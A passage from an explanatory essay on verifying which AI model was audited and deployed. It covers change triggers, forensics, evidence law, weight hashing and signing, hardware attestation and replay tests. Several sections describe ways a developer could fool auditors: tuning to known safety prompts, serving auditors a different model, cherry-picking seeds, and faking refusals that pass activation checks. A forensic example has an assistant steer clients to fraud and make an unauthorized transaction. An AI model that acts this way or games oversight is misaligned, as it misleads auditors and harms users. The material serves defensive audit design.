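- A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or introduces a new dangerous capability. The provider must then carry out a full re-evaluation.
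- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing, the tools or the computing allowed for each answer. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

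Harbor's developer rewrote the system prompt on April 1. That change would set off the component trigger immediately. If the new prompt made answers much shorter, it would probably set off the drift trigger too. If refusals fell from 97 in 100 to 80 in 100, the capability trigger would require a full re-evaluation.

One objection is that providers would tune their models to the tests. A provider that knows which 500 safety prompts are used can keep its model's answers to them the same while the model's behavior changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall accept this and suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. These measures would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

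The component trigger is harder to game in this way because it depends on whether the provider changed part of the system, not on how the system scored. It also comes first in practice, since outsiders don't know when to rerun the tests until the provider discloses a change. But outsiders can't easily tell when the provider has left a change out of the log. The drift trigger can help, because a shift in answers with no matching log entry gives an auditor a specific question to ask.

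Companies would probably also object to the burden. A large service may adjust its filters often, and each disclosure creates paperwork and invites scrutiny. The study cites aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where firms already follow formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. Logging a minor filter change with a date should take little work, and the expensive re-evaluation would follow only if behavior had changed.

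### What an investigator can preserve

A chain of custody also helps after something has gone wrong, when an investigator has to work out which system caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigator can collect, preserve and conclude depends largely on the investigator's access to the system. They divide access into three idealized levels.

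| Access | Typical investigator | What the investigator can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The developer | Hashed and signed weights and training data, checkpoints, and a record of how the model was made |
| Partial (grey-box) | A company that uses another firm's model in its product | Dated copies of logs, prompts, settings, tool calls and the documents the system consults |
| None (black-box) | An outside regulator | Transcripts, times, and the version name that the provider reports |

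They illustrate the levels with an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The developer traces the behavior to training examples that someone had corrupted. The financial firm finds that its own document store alone doesn't reproduce the behavior, which narrows the possible causes. The regulator can show that the assistant behaved badly, but not whether the fault lay in the model or in what it was given to read. By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model.

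Investigators of ordinary computers first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this practice to AI systems. The contents of the processors' memory disappear first, sometimes before a single request is finished. The full text the model received, including the system prompt and any documents the system looked up, usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Logs last longer if the operator keeps them. Weights and training data are the most stable and often explain the most, but the developer usually holds them, so outsiders tend to end up without either these or the short-lived evidence.

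The regulator most needs a verifiable, timestamped link between the observed behavior and the exact model version, settings and documents that produced it. Without that link, the regulator has to assume that the model now available is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat establishing this link as an open research problem, and describe their procedure as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

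This advice is still useful to auditors, who often have no more access than the regulator. An auditor can't recover the state of a provider's servers six months after a test. During the test, however, the auditor can save the time of every request, the settings, and the version name in every response, and ask the developer for a dated record of the system prompt and filters in use. A developer willing to provide that record can do so easily at the time, but may no longer have it six months later.

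### A service that changes on purpose

The comparison with drug samples is weakest on the purpose of custody. Police lock up a sample to keep it unchanged, so any unexplained change suggests carelessness or tampering. A provider changes its service deliberately, often for good reasons. If someone discovers a phrase that makes Harbor help with break-ins, the developer should block it that afternoon rather than preserve the flaw for the audit. A chain of custody for a deployed model should therefore record what changed and when, without treating change as a fault.

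Unlike a drug trial, an audit also has to connect the test to what came after it. The jury in a drug trial wants to know what was in the bag on the day police seized it, so the chain of custody can end when the laboratory has tested the sample. Readers of an audit want to know about the model in use today, so the chain has to continue for as long as the model is in service.

A developer can copy a model's weights exactly and keep the evaluated snapshot for as long as it likes, whereas laboratory tests can use up a sample of powder. If a question comes up in May, an auditor can compare the March snapshot with the current service by running the same test on both. Deleting the snapshot makes this comparison impossible, so audit agreements should specify how long the developer must keep it.

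### When the holder of the model makes the gap

A developer controls the model being audited and benefits from a good result. The prosecution was in the same position in *Cardenas* and *Ladd*, where police and a state laboratory held the evidence it wanted to use. The rule that gaps go to weight was tolerable there because the defense could challenge the chain in front of the people who had to judge it. In *Ladd*, the defense lawyer's questioning of the state chemist exposed the laboratory's poor security, and the jurors could discount the results accordingly. Leaving a gap to weight achieves little if an audit's readers don't know the gap exists, and they may see only the figure of 97 refusals in 100.

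The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Mendel* (1984) shows how the chain of custody can fail when an interested party controls the samples. Before shipping cows, the cattle dealer Albert Mendel & Son had to send blood from each one to a laboratory for disease testing. Veterinarians often signed blank forms and left the blood at the farm for the company to deliver. The government alleged that the company had substituted blood from healthy bulls. Later tests established that samples supposedly taken from hundreds of cows had come from no more than two animals.

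The company argued on appeal that the government's own chain of custody for the blood was inadequate, but the Second Circuit upheld its conviction for false statements. The court ordered a new trial for Ernest Mendel, the firm's vice-president, because the judge had misled his lawyers about which testimony would count. The disease laboratory may have tested every vial correctly, but its results gave no information about the cows. An auditor who tests whatever copy of a model the developer supplies is in much the same position.

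For audits, the rule is sound when the report discloses the gap and the gap is either small or outside the developer's control. If the auditor's computer loses two of Harbor's 100 transcripts, readers can allow for that, since even two wrong answers would barely change the result. The rule is not sound when the developer caused the gap and has the records that would close it. The officer in *Cardenas* had died and could not explain what happened to the paper bag, but a developer can usually look up which snapshot it released and when it changed the system prompt. If it won't disclose this, the finding should extend only as far as the last link that someone can show. This is less drastic than excluding evidence from a trial, because readers still get a finding.

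Developers have two reasonable objections. One is that announcing a new filter may help attackers get around it, but the auditor can keep the details confidential, as with a secret system prompt. The other is that companies often take part in audits voluntarily, and may stop if every undocumented change invalidates a finding. Some probably would, but if a finding stays in force after unknown changes and readers aren't warned, they can end up more confident than they would be with no audit. A company can also keep its finding valid by maintaining the log.

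Unfavorable findings need the opposite treatment. Suppose the March test had shown that Harbor helped with most of the break-in requests. The developer shouldn't be able to dismiss that result in May just by saying that it has since changed the system. The finding should stand until the developer documents the change and a new test shows that the behavior has improved. Otherwise a developer could escape any bad result by keeping poor records.

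## Hash values and signed certificates for model weights

To connect Harbor's March test with its release, someone has to show that the files tested and the files released are identical. Since December 1, 2017, US federal courts have let a qualified person do this for digital evidence by comparing the hashes of the original and the copy and certifying that they match. Nobody has to testify about the copying unless the other side disputes it.

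### Evidence that needs no live witness

Some exhibits are self-authenticating, meaning a court accepts them as genuine without a witness or other outside proof. Rule 902 lists them, starting with public documents that bear an official seal (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Evid. 902 (Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating)*).

Rule 902(11) covers business records. The person who keeps the record, or another qualified person, certifies that someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the events, and that the business made and kept such records as a regular practice. A developer's daily log of which model snapshot it had in service would be a natural candidate for this kind of certification.

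Rule 902(14) covers "data copied from an electronic device, storage medium, or file". The advisory committee gave its reasoning in a note to the *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. If the hashes of the original and the copy differ, the two are not identical. If the hashes are the same, it is "highly improbable" that the files differ. (A companion rule, 902(13), covers records that a machine generates.)

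The committee also wanted to save parties the expense of bringing witnesses to court, only for the opponent to accept the evidence or leave it unchallenged. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone, uses a hash value to check the copy, and sends it to a colleague in Atlanta, who finds incriminating text messages. Both technicians had to testify before the rule, but now the first can provide a certificate instead and only the colleague has to appear.

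A certificate under Rule 902(14) has four requirements.

- A qualified person must make it. According to The Sedona Conference, this is someone who could have given the same evidence in court, either from direct knowledge or as an expert.
- It must be in writing and contain everything the witness would have had to say. The Sedona Conference recommends listing each file with its hash before and after copying, the date and time, and the hardware and software used.
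- The proponent must give the opponent reasonable written notice before the trial, and make the data and the certificate available for inspection.
- The opponent must have a fair opportunity to challenge them, which may include time to hire a technical expert.

With a certificate, the opponent must raise any dispute, but the burden of proof stays with the proponent. If the opponent objects, the proponent still has to bring the witness. States continue to adopt similar rules, most recently Arkansas, through its Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026).

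The procedure works only if someone computed a hash at the start. The Sedona Conference warns that many litigants drag files onto a storage device and so have no original hash to compare with later. An auditor who didn't record the hash of Harbor's weights in March would likewise have no original hash to compare with in May.

### Hashing a model

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The Sedona Conference puts the odds that two different data sets share a hash at less than one in a billion. For SHA-256, the chance that two different files match by accident is far smaller, about 1 in 10^77.

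Developers usually store a large model's weights in several files, called shards, alongside smaller files for settings and for splitting text into pieces. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest that lists every file with its hash, instead of a separate signature for each file, which would be awkward to check.

The table uses a tiny hypothetical model with three shards, each containing a single digit. It gives the first eight characters of each shard's SHA-256 hash before and after someone changes the 3 to a 5.

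| Shard | Original contents | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | 2 | d4735e3a | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 3 | 4e074085 | ef2d127d |

The third shard's new hash has no visible relation to the old one. The same would happen if someone changed one number among billions in a real shard. Anyone who recomputes the hashes can tell which file changed, but not how large the change was or whether it affects the model's behavior.

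Hashing the manifest produces a root hash, a single value that identifies the whole model. In the example, the root hash would also change, because one line of the manifest has changed.

For very large files, a developer can hash pieces of each file separately. One way to combine these hashes is a Merkle tree. Software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the root, remains. If the model has 1,024 pieces, an inspector can confirm that any piece belongs under the root using only that piece and ten other hashes. The inspector can therefore spot-check a model in practice without reading all of it.

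The committee's reasoning about probability covers accidental matches, but an auditor also has to consider a developer that makes both files and gives them matching hashes on purpose. This is possible with MD5, an older function that The Sedona Conference lists among the most common. The makers of the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used an MD5 weakness to pass their software off as Microsoft's, although The Sedona Conference describes such manipulation as achieved only in laboratories. A developer could in principle give the auditor a cautious model and serve customers a different one with the same MD5 hash. Nobody has publicly shown how to do this with SHA-256, so audits should use that or a newer function.

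### Signatures and timestamps

Someone who can replace a model's files can often replace the manifest published beside them. So the publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the manifest has changed at all.

The main standard for signing model weights is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate file that contains the list of hashes and one signature over all of them, so the model's own files don't change. Publishers can sign with their own keys or use a system called Sigstore.

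With Sigstore, a developer doesn't have to guard a private key for years. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, Sigstore combines an identity login, a digital signature and a public log. The signer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that soon expires. The software signs the manifest, and the log records the signature, the signer's identity and the time of signing, which makes backdating difficult. If Harbor's developer logged a signed manifest on March 1, it couldn't replace the weights in May and claim that the new ones were the originals.

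CoSAI recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. The two signatures would link the training checkpoint to the release in the chain of custody. CoSAI also envisions signed claims about a model's properties, including test scores. Harbor's auditor could sign a statement that the model with a certain root hash refused 97 of 100 requests. A reader would then know exactly which weights the finding was about and that the auditor vouched for it.

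### Who signs and hashes models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025, including a 131-gigabyte version of Meta's Llama 3.1. A customer downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs a free program to verify the signature. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta vouches for them.

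OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each model under the uploader's identity, so that users could distinguish a real Meta upload from an impostor's. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. Before running the check, users must make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files.

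These companies sign models that people download. Replicate, which hosts models, applies hashes to a live service and keeps the older versions they identify available through its API. An evaluator can record a version's hash during a test and request the same version later. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they studied, and they treat Replicate as proof that public binding already works in production.

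Replicate's practice shows that binding is affordable and compatible with a commercial service. A customer may not know a model's numerical precision, but a new quantized copy would have a different hash. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version named in the request, because the hash is only a label supplied by the company that controls the computers.

### What a matching hash leaves open

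A hash describes a stored file, so an inspector may find the right weights on a disk while the service uses another copy stored elsewhere. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from the machine about what it loaded, is meant to address this.

A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, filters or routing. The developer can hash those files too, but they change so often that their hashes are mainly useful for finding out when a change happened.

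A harmless change of file format also changes the hash, so it no longer matches the original. One remedy is to hash the weights themselves, in a fixed order and notation, instead of the file that holds them. Two files in different formats would then produce the same hash if they held the same weights.

Quantization is harder because it changes the numbers. A user may have a valid signature for the full-precision weights but run a quantized copy that someone else made. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this gap among quantized models on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site. Quantizing the same weights twice doesn't always produce identical files, so a hash mismatch could be innocent or a sign of tampering. The study recommends recording the computing environment and making quantization deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. Anyone with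 the original weights could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Sharif's proposed internet standard would have publishers sign both the full-precision and the quantized weights.

Even a perfect match says little about quality, and CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### Committing to secret weights

An outsider can't recompute the hash of weights that the developer keeps secret. But the developer can publish the hash now and let a trusted inspector check it later. Cryptographers call this a commitment. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.

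A short system prompt needs more care, because anyone who guesses the wording can hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and keeping the string to show the inspector.

For Harbor, the procedure could work as follows.

1. Before the test, the developer publishes the root hash of harbor-0301 in a public log and states that this is the snapshot under test.
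2. On March 1, the inspector computes the hash on the computers that will run the test and confirms that it matches.
3. On March 15, the developer states publicly that the alias "harbor" now leads to the weights with that hash.
4. On dates of the inspector's own choosing, the inspector computes the hash again on the computers that serve customers.

The inspector never has to take away a copy of the weights. The public statements are necessary because a developer could otherwise publish hashes for ten checkpoints and later choose whichever one suited it. In April, the inspector would find that the hash of the quantized weights no longer matched. If the developer hadn't already announced the change, the inspector could report it and suspend the finding.

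### Voting machines and slot machines

Two industries already check that software in use matches the version that was tested. The US Election Assistance Commission certifies voting systems after an accredited laboratory has tested them, though states choose whether to require certification. A controlled procedure called a trusted build produces the final software from source code that the laboratory has examined, and the laboratory records the hashes. The manufacturer must give election officials a way to check that their machines still have that software.

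How often officials check depends on the state. Since 2021, Texas has required them to show before each election that nobody has altered the code on a sample of machines. If the hashes don't match, officials would normally keep the machine out of use until they can explain the difference or reinstall the certified software. The commission can also withdraw a system's certification if the manufacturer changes the system without approval.

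Casino regulators tend to check more often. Many use standards from Gaming Laboratories International, a private testing company. Under its standard for slot machines, the machine checks its own critical software by hash and stops play if the check fails. An inspector must also be able to check the software with separate equipment, since a rigged machine could report whatever hash the inspector expects. Inspectors typically do this when a casino installs a machine, and sometimes before the casino pays a very large jackpot.

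The company's standard for online gambling is a closer parallel to AI, because the software runs on the operator's servers. It calls for checking the software at installation, at least once every 24 hours, and on demand. It also requires a way for an independent party to verify the software.

Both industries have an advantage over AI audits because an outside laboratory examines the software and establishes the reference version, so nobody has to trust a hash supplied by the manufacturer. But inspectors can be dishonest too. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, a programmer at Nevada's Gaming Control Board, used his position to rig slot machines to pay out after a particular sequence of coins. An AI inspector would also need supervision, perhaps from a second inspector who repeats some of the checks.

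AI developers could not reasonably wait for a laboratory to approve each urgent fix. But weights usually change less often than prompts and filters, so an audit could apply the casino approach to the weights, checking them frequently against an approved hash, and require only a dated log for the rest.

### How far Rule 902(14) carries over

The rule applies almost completely to open weights, which anyone can download. A reader can compute the hash of the released files and compare it with the one in the audit report, without relying on anybody's certificate. The reader still has to trust that the auditor tested those files. The auditor is the right person to certify that, and should list the dates, files and software as a court would want. A matching hash doesn't show that a company hosting the model uses the same files, unless someone can also check the company's copy.

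The same rule could be applied to closed weights, but it would lose much of the protection it provides in court. There, the opponent can inspect the copied data and hire an expert to examine it, so the person who signs the certificate has to expect scrutiny. With a closed model, the developer holds both the tested files and the deployed ones, so nobody outside the company can repeat the hash calculation. The qualified person who signs the certificate would most likely be one of the developer's employees.

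A certificate from an employee is still better than an unsigned assurance, because a named person makes a precise claim that a later inspection could disprove, and that person can be penalized for a false certificate in court. But it shouldn't be enough for an important safety finding, for which an independent inspector should compute the hash during the test and again, without warning, on the computers that serve customers. The inspector could then certify that the same weights were present both times. This is strong evidence of which weights the developer stored, but weaker evidence of which weights produced the answer to any particular customer.

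## Proving which model ran: hardware attestation, replay and cryptographic proof

Hashing the weights on Harbor's servers identifies the file stored there, but it doesn't show an inspector whether that file produced the answer on a customer's screen. Three techniques can connect a single answer to particular weights. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of the software and data it loaded. In replay, someone with a trusted copy of the model recomputes the answer. In cryptographic proof, the provider supplies a mathematical argument that it ran the computation correctly. Each technique produces evidence through a technical process, so a court would want some reason to think the process works.

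### Evidence from a process or system

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a proponent authenticate an item with "evidence describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". Suppose a company offers a printout of the times an employee's key card opened an office door. Even if nobody remembers seeing the door open, someone who knows the system can authenticate the printout by explaining that each card has its own number, that the reader sends the number to a central computer, and that the computer's clock is correct.

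Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let the proponent authenticate electronically generated records with a written certification. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* require a qualified person to certify that the electronic system "produces an accurate result", and the proponent must give the same notice as for certified business records. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives website contents, app data and a security system's entry records as examples.

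A developer's server log could qualify too. Harbor's log might list the time of every request and the snapshot that answered it, and an engineer could certify that the log is accurate. The engineer would need to explain in the certificate how the snapshot's name gets into the log. If the software copies the name from the customer's request, the log accurately records what customers asked for but is not evidence of which weights answered them.

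### Whether the rule belongs under authentication

In *The Challenge that the Advent of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools Poses...*, the evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried (2025) argues for repealing Rule 901(b)(9) because it confuses authenticity with reliability. The other examples in Rule 901(b) concern a particular item, such as a letter that a witness recognizes, whereas Rule 901(b)(9) concerns a system that can generate any number of items, each of which still needs authenticating. He thinks the low standard for authentication shouldn't govern whether a system works. For AI evidence, he would have the judge decide that question under the stricter Rule 104(a).

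Daniel Capra, a law professor and the advisory committee's reporter, agreed in an October 2025 reply that the rule conflates the two questions, but he warned that repeal could have unintended effects on evidence from simple machines, such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. In December 2025, Furman reported that the committee considered the rule "an odd fit for an authenticity rule" but wouldn't eliminate it without studying the machines not covered by proposed Rule 707, which addresses AI output.

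*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* essay, reports a search of federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that found only 19 discussing authentication under the rule. The proponent had relied on the rule in just two of them. More often, the court mentioned it as an option, or the opponent argued that the proponent should have used it. Thirteen of the 19 also discussed testimony from a witness with knowledge, which could often authenticate the evidence instead.

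Almost all the disputes involved phones, computers or location trackers, and none involved scales. The rule may still be useful for scales, because the essay could count only written opinions, and lawyers may seldom argue about a scale. The cases support Imwinkelried's complaint. A federal court in Mississippi, for example, refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates didn't address the accuracy of the system. The essay still recommends keeping the rule for now, since some computer data might otherwise reach a jury without a check on its accuracy.

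Imwinkelried's distinction is useful for audits, where "accurate result" could refer to the language model's answers or to the system that reports which model gave them. Authentication requires only the reporting system to be accurate. If Harbor tells a customer that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the transcript is wrong but still authentic. The auditor must also connect the reporting system to the particular transcript. Proof that a type of chip correctly reports what software it is running doesn't show which model gave an answer that came from some other chip.

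### *State v. Chun*: one approved version, many machines

Breath-testing machines raise a problem similar to that of a deployed AI model. Experts can examine the software once, but prosecutors then use results from hundreds of machines the experts never saw. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* (2008), twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110 MKIII-C, which was replacing the state's older machines. A retired judge heard four months of testimony on the device, and experts for both sides later examined its source code.

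The court held that the Alcotest was generally reliable when it ran New Jersey Firmware version 3.11, the software built into the device. But when a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much and the machine required a third, an error in the code could make it miscalculate the final alcohol level. The printout still gave the correct measurements for each sample, so the court could order the state to recalculate the affected results. An auditor who keeps the full transcripts as well as the score can correct a scoring error in the same way.

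For later versions of the firmware, the court imposed three requirements:

- The state must lock the firmware so that only the manufacturer can change it.
- Each machine must print its firmware version on every report.
- The state must announce changes in enough detail to identify them. A general notice that the firmware had changed would "not suffice".

Approving the software version didn't prove that a particular machine was working. The state also had to produce records of the machine's calibration and testing, make its operator available for questioning, and recalibrate every machine twice a year. In a 2019 New Jersey appeal, nobody disputed that the device had used version 3.11, and the court then turned to the certificates for its thermometers. In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the state's Supreme Court had found that calibrating an Alcotest without a thermometer traceable to national standards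 undermined the device's reliability, even though the software was the approved version.

An AI provider could easily print a version number with each response, much like the snapshot names many APIs already return, but auditors would have to trust the provider that it was accurate. With hardware attestation, the chip would sign the version label, making a false label much harder to produce.

### How remote attestation works

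A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that isolates the software running in it and encrypts its memory. It is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software the TEE is running before sending it anything.

1. The TEE starts a software image, which is a complete package of the programs it will run. The hardware computes hashes of the firmware and the image as they load. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
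2. The software generates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key inside the TEE.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the measurements and the public key. It uses a secret signing key that it is designed never to release.
4. The outsider checks the signature against the hardware vendor's public key, and compares the measurements with those of software she already trusts.
5. She encrypts her data with the TEE's public key. Only the software she has just checked can decrypt it.

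The measurements identify the software but don't show that it does what it should. Someone still has to read the code, as the experts did in *Chun*. If the developer publishes the code and build instructions, anyone can rebuild the image and check whether the measurements match.

### Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to audits in which neither side trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal test questions that the developer could train on. In the paper's design, both sides send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test without showing either side the other's secrets.

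In the optional **Prepare** stage, the developer sends its full-precision weights to a TEE, which quantizes them, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement linking the two hashes. This helps with the gap described earlier, in which a publisher signs one set of weights and users run a quantized copy. Outsiders can see that the copy came from the original without repeating the conversion.

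The auditor sends the test code and questions to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the developer sends it the model's weights. The TEE runs the test in an isolated sandbox, which stops faulty or malicious code from interfering with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single overall score and a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the weights, code and questions.

Inference means running a model to get an answer. A trusted execution environment that serves customers fetches the published statements, then loads the developer's weights and stops if their hash doesn't match the one in the statements. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed statement that covers the weights, her prompt, the answer and the audit score. If the answer reveals a fault that the audit missed, she can show the signed statement to a regulator.

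With this system, a Harbor customer could get an answer with evidence that it came from the weights that refused 97 of 100 requests. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers they studied offered such evidence.

The signed statement from the prepare stage shows where the quantized weights came from, but not how similarly the quantized and full-precision models behave. By itself, it doesn't support Schnabl and colleagues' claim that the stage can convince outsiders that an audit of the quantized model is a valid approximation for the full one. In their test of general knowledge, the quantized model got 51.4 percent of the questions right and the full-precision model 58.9 percent, although the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could handle at once. An auditor who tested only the quantized Harbor would need to repeat at least some of the tests on the full-precision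 version.

### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, storing each of its numbers in 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. The TEE had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models, so the model ran on an ordinary processor, or CPU. Speeds and prices below are per token, which is a word or piece of a word.

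| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| The same number of CPU cores, no TEE | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE, full precision | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model on a CPU without a TEE cost 21.7 times as much as running it on the GPU, which is the paper's headline figure. Adding the TEE for attestation slowed the CPU by only about 10 percent, but it required renting a larger machine, which raised the cost to about 48 times that of the GPU.

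Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, also have TEE features. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production system using them might cost as little as five times the price of ordinary inference, or about 60 cents per 100,000 tokens at the prices in the table. They didn't test this, so a decision about a real service shouldn't rely heavily on the figure. They also warn that very large models may not fit, because the GPU features they considered didn't work across several chips.

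The slow prototype may still be good enough for the audit. If a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B gave 500-token answers to Harbor's 100 requests, each answer would take four and a half minutes. That is too slow for customers, but the whole test would take about seven and a half hours and cost around $3.

### What attestation leaves to trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation must trust the hardware vendor, which was AWS in the prototype. AWS also hosts commercial models, so it would have an interest in the result of an audit of one of them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that readers can choose which vendor to trust. But each additional vendor creates another place where the weights or the test questions could leak.

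Researchers have also broken TEEs in several ways, such as by inferring secrets from a chip's behavior or by making two memory addresses refer to the same location. The measurements identify the software and firmware, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws, but it can't screen for flaws that nobody has reported.

The signed statement covers only what the system's designers include in it. If Harbor's system prompt or filters are on a separate machine, the developer could change them without affecting the attestation. The developer could also send auditors' requests to attested machines and everyone else's to ordinary ones. Customers can detect this only if their software requests the signed statement and checks it. A provider that wants the public to rely on attestation should therefore build the check into its app and let outsiders inspect the app's code.

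### Why a replayed answer may differ

Replay needs no special hardware. The verifier, who might be an inspector with confidential access to the weights, gives a trusted copy of the model the same prompt and compares its answer with the provider's, but the two may not match even if the provider is honest.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. A GPU performs many additions at once, and their order can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of other requests it is handling. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, and every later word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025)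 cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different answers.

Honest providers would fail if the verifier demanded an exact match, but a provider could use different weights without being caught if the verifier accepted any plausible answer. Karvonen and colleagues use a statistical test. The verifier starts by assuming that the provider used the agreed weights, precision and settings, so that any mismatches come from harmless rounding, and rejects that assumption only if the mismatches are too large for rounding to explain.

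### Checking the provider's tokens

Token-DiFR works because the randomness in a model's output can be reproduced. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random-looking number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so two computers with the same seed add the same numbers.

The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the trusted model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. For each token, the verifier calculates

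gap = (*s*ᵥ + *T* × *r*ᵥ) − (*s*ₚ + *T* × *r*ₚ)

where *s* is the model's score for a token, *r* is the random number from the seed and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls the amount of randomness. The letter v marks the token the verifier would have picked, and p the token the provider actually returned. If they are the same token, the gap is zero.

Suppose Harbor's answer begins "I won't", but the verifier's copy would have picked "I can't". If the verifier's totals are 5.40 for "can't" and 5.39 for "won't", the gap is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. If the answer had begun "I will", with a total of 1.20, the gap would be 4.20, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps large gaps so that one outlier can't dominate the average, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with a threshold set from runs on trusted machines.

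Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. The method could detect a model quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Subtler changes took longer to detect; lowering the precision of the model's stored record of the conversation, for example, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

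Results were worse when the provider and verifier used different hardware. For the largest model, the basic method then couldn't reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1, although combining the gaps in other ways restored good performance. One standard software package ran the correct weights but produced gaps about as large as those from a deliberate cut in precision. The researchers left that package out of their main baseline and concluded that users must decide which differences to accept.

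Replay can also catch honest mistakes that a hash would miss. Anthropic disclosed a bug that for weeks kept its service from selecting the model's most likely tokens, and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The stored weights could have matched their hash throughout.

The auditor, not the provider, should choose the seeds. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 80 percent of the time. A provider that could try two seeds and submit whichever answer looked better would appear to refuse 96 percent of the time, and every submitted answer would pass the replay.

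### When a match doesn't show authorship

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a quicker test, Activation-DiFR, which uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The provider sends a compressed sample of the activations with each answer, and the verifier compares it with the same sample computed from a trusted copy of the model. The test can detect 4-bit quantization from just two tokens and doesn't require a shared seed.

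But the match shows only that the text and the activations are consistent with the model, not that the model wrote the text. Harbor's developer could write 100 polite refusals by hand, run them through the genuine weights and submit the resulting activations, which would match. Similarly, matching a letter to a particular typewriter doesn't establish who composed it.

This weakness matters less if the worry is that a provider will cut costs by running a cheaper model, because the provider would have to run the expensive model anyway to produce the right activations. In a safety audit, though, the provider may be willing to pay for extra computing to get a better score. An auditor should therefore use Token-DiFR for the test transcripts, since handwritten refusals would contain many tokens that the model wouldn't have picked with the auditor's seeds.

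### Reproducing every bit

A statistical test leaves some room for cheating within the range it accepts as rounding error. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to close this gap by reproducing the rounding. The paper mainly concerns agreements between rival countries, where one side might cheat if it expected to go undetected.

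Cankaya found that most of the apparent randomness on NVIDIA chips is predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the conditions were the same. The exceptions came from a few routines, used with some quantized models, that add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations happen to finish. To reproduce a result, the verifier needs five pieces of information:

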